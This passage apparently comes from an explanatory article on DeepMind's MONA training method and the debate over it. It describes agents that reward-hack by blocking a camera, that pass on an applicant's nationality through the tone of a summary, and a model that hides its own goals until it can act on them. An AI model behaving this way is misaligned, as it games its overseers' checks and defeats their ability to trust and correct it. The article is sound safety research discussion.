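| Camera | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Up to 2 points, for two boxes | One box in 7.7% of runs, hack in 91.5% |
| Camera | MONA | Up to 1 point, for one box | One box in 99.9% of runs, no hacks |

MONA might have worked only because the models never came across the hacks. To check this, Farquhar and colleagues started one camera experiment with an agent that always blocked the camera. The agent stopped doing this after training with MONA, so the method can remove a hack that a model already uses.

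For the near-perfect result in the grid, the researchers calculated the approval from a complete solution to the task. This is equivalent to having an overseer who already knows the best move in every position, which real overseers rarely would.

### Basing approval on observed results

Approval can itself depend on results. An overseer could let the agent finish the task, add up the rewards it earned and use the total as the approval for its first action. Then A_t = γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …, and MONA has the same objective as ordinary reinforcement learning.

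Farquhar and colleagues list several ways to decide on approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

1. The overseer predicts whether the action would help if they finished the task themselves.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on.
3. A better forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market, makes the prediction.
4. The overseer finishes the task in an accurate simulation, and the result determines the approval.
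5. The agent finishes the task in a simulation.
6. The agent finishes the task in the real world.

They expect it will often be best for the overseer to predict how useful an action will be if the agent continues the task. This gives the agent more freedom than requiring that the overseer be able to finish it.

In the loan task, the researchers also tested approval based on results. A frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the summary earned approval if the decision was right. The hack came back because the model in training learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen copy to the right decision, so nationality influenced the copy's decisions without the copy detecting it. For the same reason, MONA can't use step labels like those in *Math-Shepherd*, which are based on final answers.

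Later results can also re-enter training through the overseer's predictions. Filan raised this with Lindner, citing an objection by Richard Ngo, who had criticised myopic training in 2020. Suppose an AI writes the first paragraph of a book, and the overseer imagines how the book will turn out. If the overseer foresees a bestseller but not that it will be propaganda for AI, they will approve the paragraph. In Filan's analysis, an overseer is safe if they don't foresee that a bad plan will succeed, or if they see how it will succeed, but is in danger if they foresee the success without seeing how it will happen.

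Lindner agreed, but thought this would rarely happen to a person who imagines the steps leading to an outcome. It is more likely with a prediction market. In the loan task, some traders might notice that a summary reveals the applicant's nationality and bet on a high reward. The overseer would see only the high price and approve the summary.

Some feedback from the world is probably harmless. In the comments on the blog post, one of the researchers recommends showing the overseer the immediate result of an action, such as the web page that opens after a click, because this would prevent many silly mistakes.

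### Matching what people endorse

A behavioural clone of the overseer would do what the overseer does, whereas a MONA agent does what the overseer approves of in advance, which may be something the overseer would never have thought of. Similarly, the labellers for PRM800K approved steps they might not have written themselves. MONA copies people's judgement about actions, not their actions or how they choose them. This includes their errors of judgement, which an agent can exploit by making a bad action look good.

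Farquhar and colleagues proved that MONA can do better than imitation. Let the approval for an action be the total reward that an expert would go on to collect after taking over from the agent. If training works perfectly, the MONA agent earns at least as much as the expert from every starting point:

V_MONA(s) ≥ V_expert(s),

where V(s) is the expected total reward from situation s onwards. Suppose that an expert driver turns left at a junction and earns 5 in total, but would have earned 7 after turning right. A perfect clone turns left, whereas the MONA agent turns right and gets the chance to improve on the expert again at the next junction.

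The proof assumes that the approval is accurate, which requires someone to know how well the expert would do after an action the expert wouldn't choose. The reward must also be worth maximising, because the theorem compares measured reward rather than what people intended.

Less accurate approval makes the agent less capable. When the researchers added random errors to the approval in the camera task, the agent failed more often. It did better if training also counted the rewards for the next few steps, but counting too many steps brought the hack back. Even with large errors, the agent performed well without hacking when training counted an intermediate number of steps.

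Heath tried a more realistic overseer for the same task. He trained one simple classifier to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it would lead to the hack. He used the difference between the two predictions as the approval. The best agent never hacked, but it pushed in a single box as intended in only 11.9% of runs.

This is weak evidence about learned approval in general. Heath's agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most of his results come from single runs. He also points out that an agent that rarely achieves anything has little chance to hack. Longer training could have made his agent competent or taught it to block the camera.

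### The dispute over capability

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, criticised the idea in 2023, when people called it process-based supervision. A member of the DeepMind team later confirmed to him that MONA was the same idea. Byrnes agrees that the method solves the narrow problem it addresses, because training can't gradually reinforce harmful behaviour for its effects in the world if those effects never reach the training signal. He thinks it would make advanced systems much less capable, for three reasons.

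The first is that the overseer lacks context. An AI designing an aeroplane might propose asking a bolt supplier at what temperature the factory tempers its steel. This may be an excellent idea, but the overseer has not spent months on the design. Because the AI is rewarded only for the rating of its next step, the overseer has to be able to pick out the one useful question from thousands of similar ones, not just confirm that it is reasonable. Byrnes suspects that this would often mean redoing much of the work.

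He also expects the AI to be bad at taking actions to learn something, because much of figuring things out is hard for an outsider to follow. Finally, the AI could not act on reasons that people don't understand. His example is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. The move baffled experts but turned out to be brilliant.

Lindner's main reply is that judging is easier than inventing. He often recognises that a student's research proposal is excellent even though he wouldn't have thought of it, so an agent trained on his approval could become a better researcher than he is. This answers the objection that the agent can't surpass its overseer. It does less to answer the aeroplane example, because many useful steps in a long project, unlike a research proposal, aren't meant to convince somebody who hasn't done the work.

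The discussion below the blog post gives a partial answer. The overseer can see everything the agent has done so far, and one researcher suggests having two AI debaters argue about which of two possible next steps is better. He accepts that the overseer's task gets harder as the record of the agent's actions gets longer. Another researcher notes that a wrong approval need not do much harm. If an overseer carelessly approves a click on a restaurant's menu instead of its booking page, they can approve going back at the next step.

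Farquhar and colleagues largely concede that a move like move 37 would be difficult or impossible to achieve with MONA. Filan, who follows computer Go, is less sure. Lee Sedol thought hard about the move and did not dismiss it, and commentators seemed to see some sense in it once it was played. Other surprising moves by Go programs make sense to people only after about ten further moves, in games that typically last 200. Filan suggests training a Go program using a strong amateur's judgement of positions as the source of approval, then measuring how far the program surpasses the amateur. This would quantify the performance lost by using MONA, at least in Go.

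The three experiments can't settle the dispute. MONA performed better on the intended goal in all of them, but the researchers had chosen tasks where the ordinary reward was faulty. If the reward is accurate and both methods are trained perfectly, MONA can at best equal ordinary reinforcement learning. Lindner says he would most like to see MONA tested on realistic tasks, which was hard when the project began because reinforcement learning over several steps did not yet work well on language models.

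Developers can adjust the trade-off by changing the length of a step. Lindner points out that chatbot training is already close to MONA because people usually rate one reply at a time. For an agent that works on its own for a day, he suggests judging its approach after an hour instead of waiting for the final result. He would choose the longest step in which the model could not do catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people could not reverse.

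Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. One of them explained that there was little serious reward hacking at the time, so developers would have given up measured performance for little benefit. That argument weakened within months, when METR reported reward hacking by leading models.

Byrnes's remaining objection is that a trained model might develop goals of its own. To predict an overseer's approval, a model has to form expectations about the future, because the overseer's rating depends on what they expect to happen. The model could start to care about those later events for their own sake, and training will reinforce this as long as it helps the model win approval for the next step. Such a model might behave well until it had a chance to pursue its own aims, and a low rating would then come too late. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call this a reasonable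 concern. MONA doesn't reward a model for committing its future self to a plan of its own, but it doesn't guarantee that the model won't.
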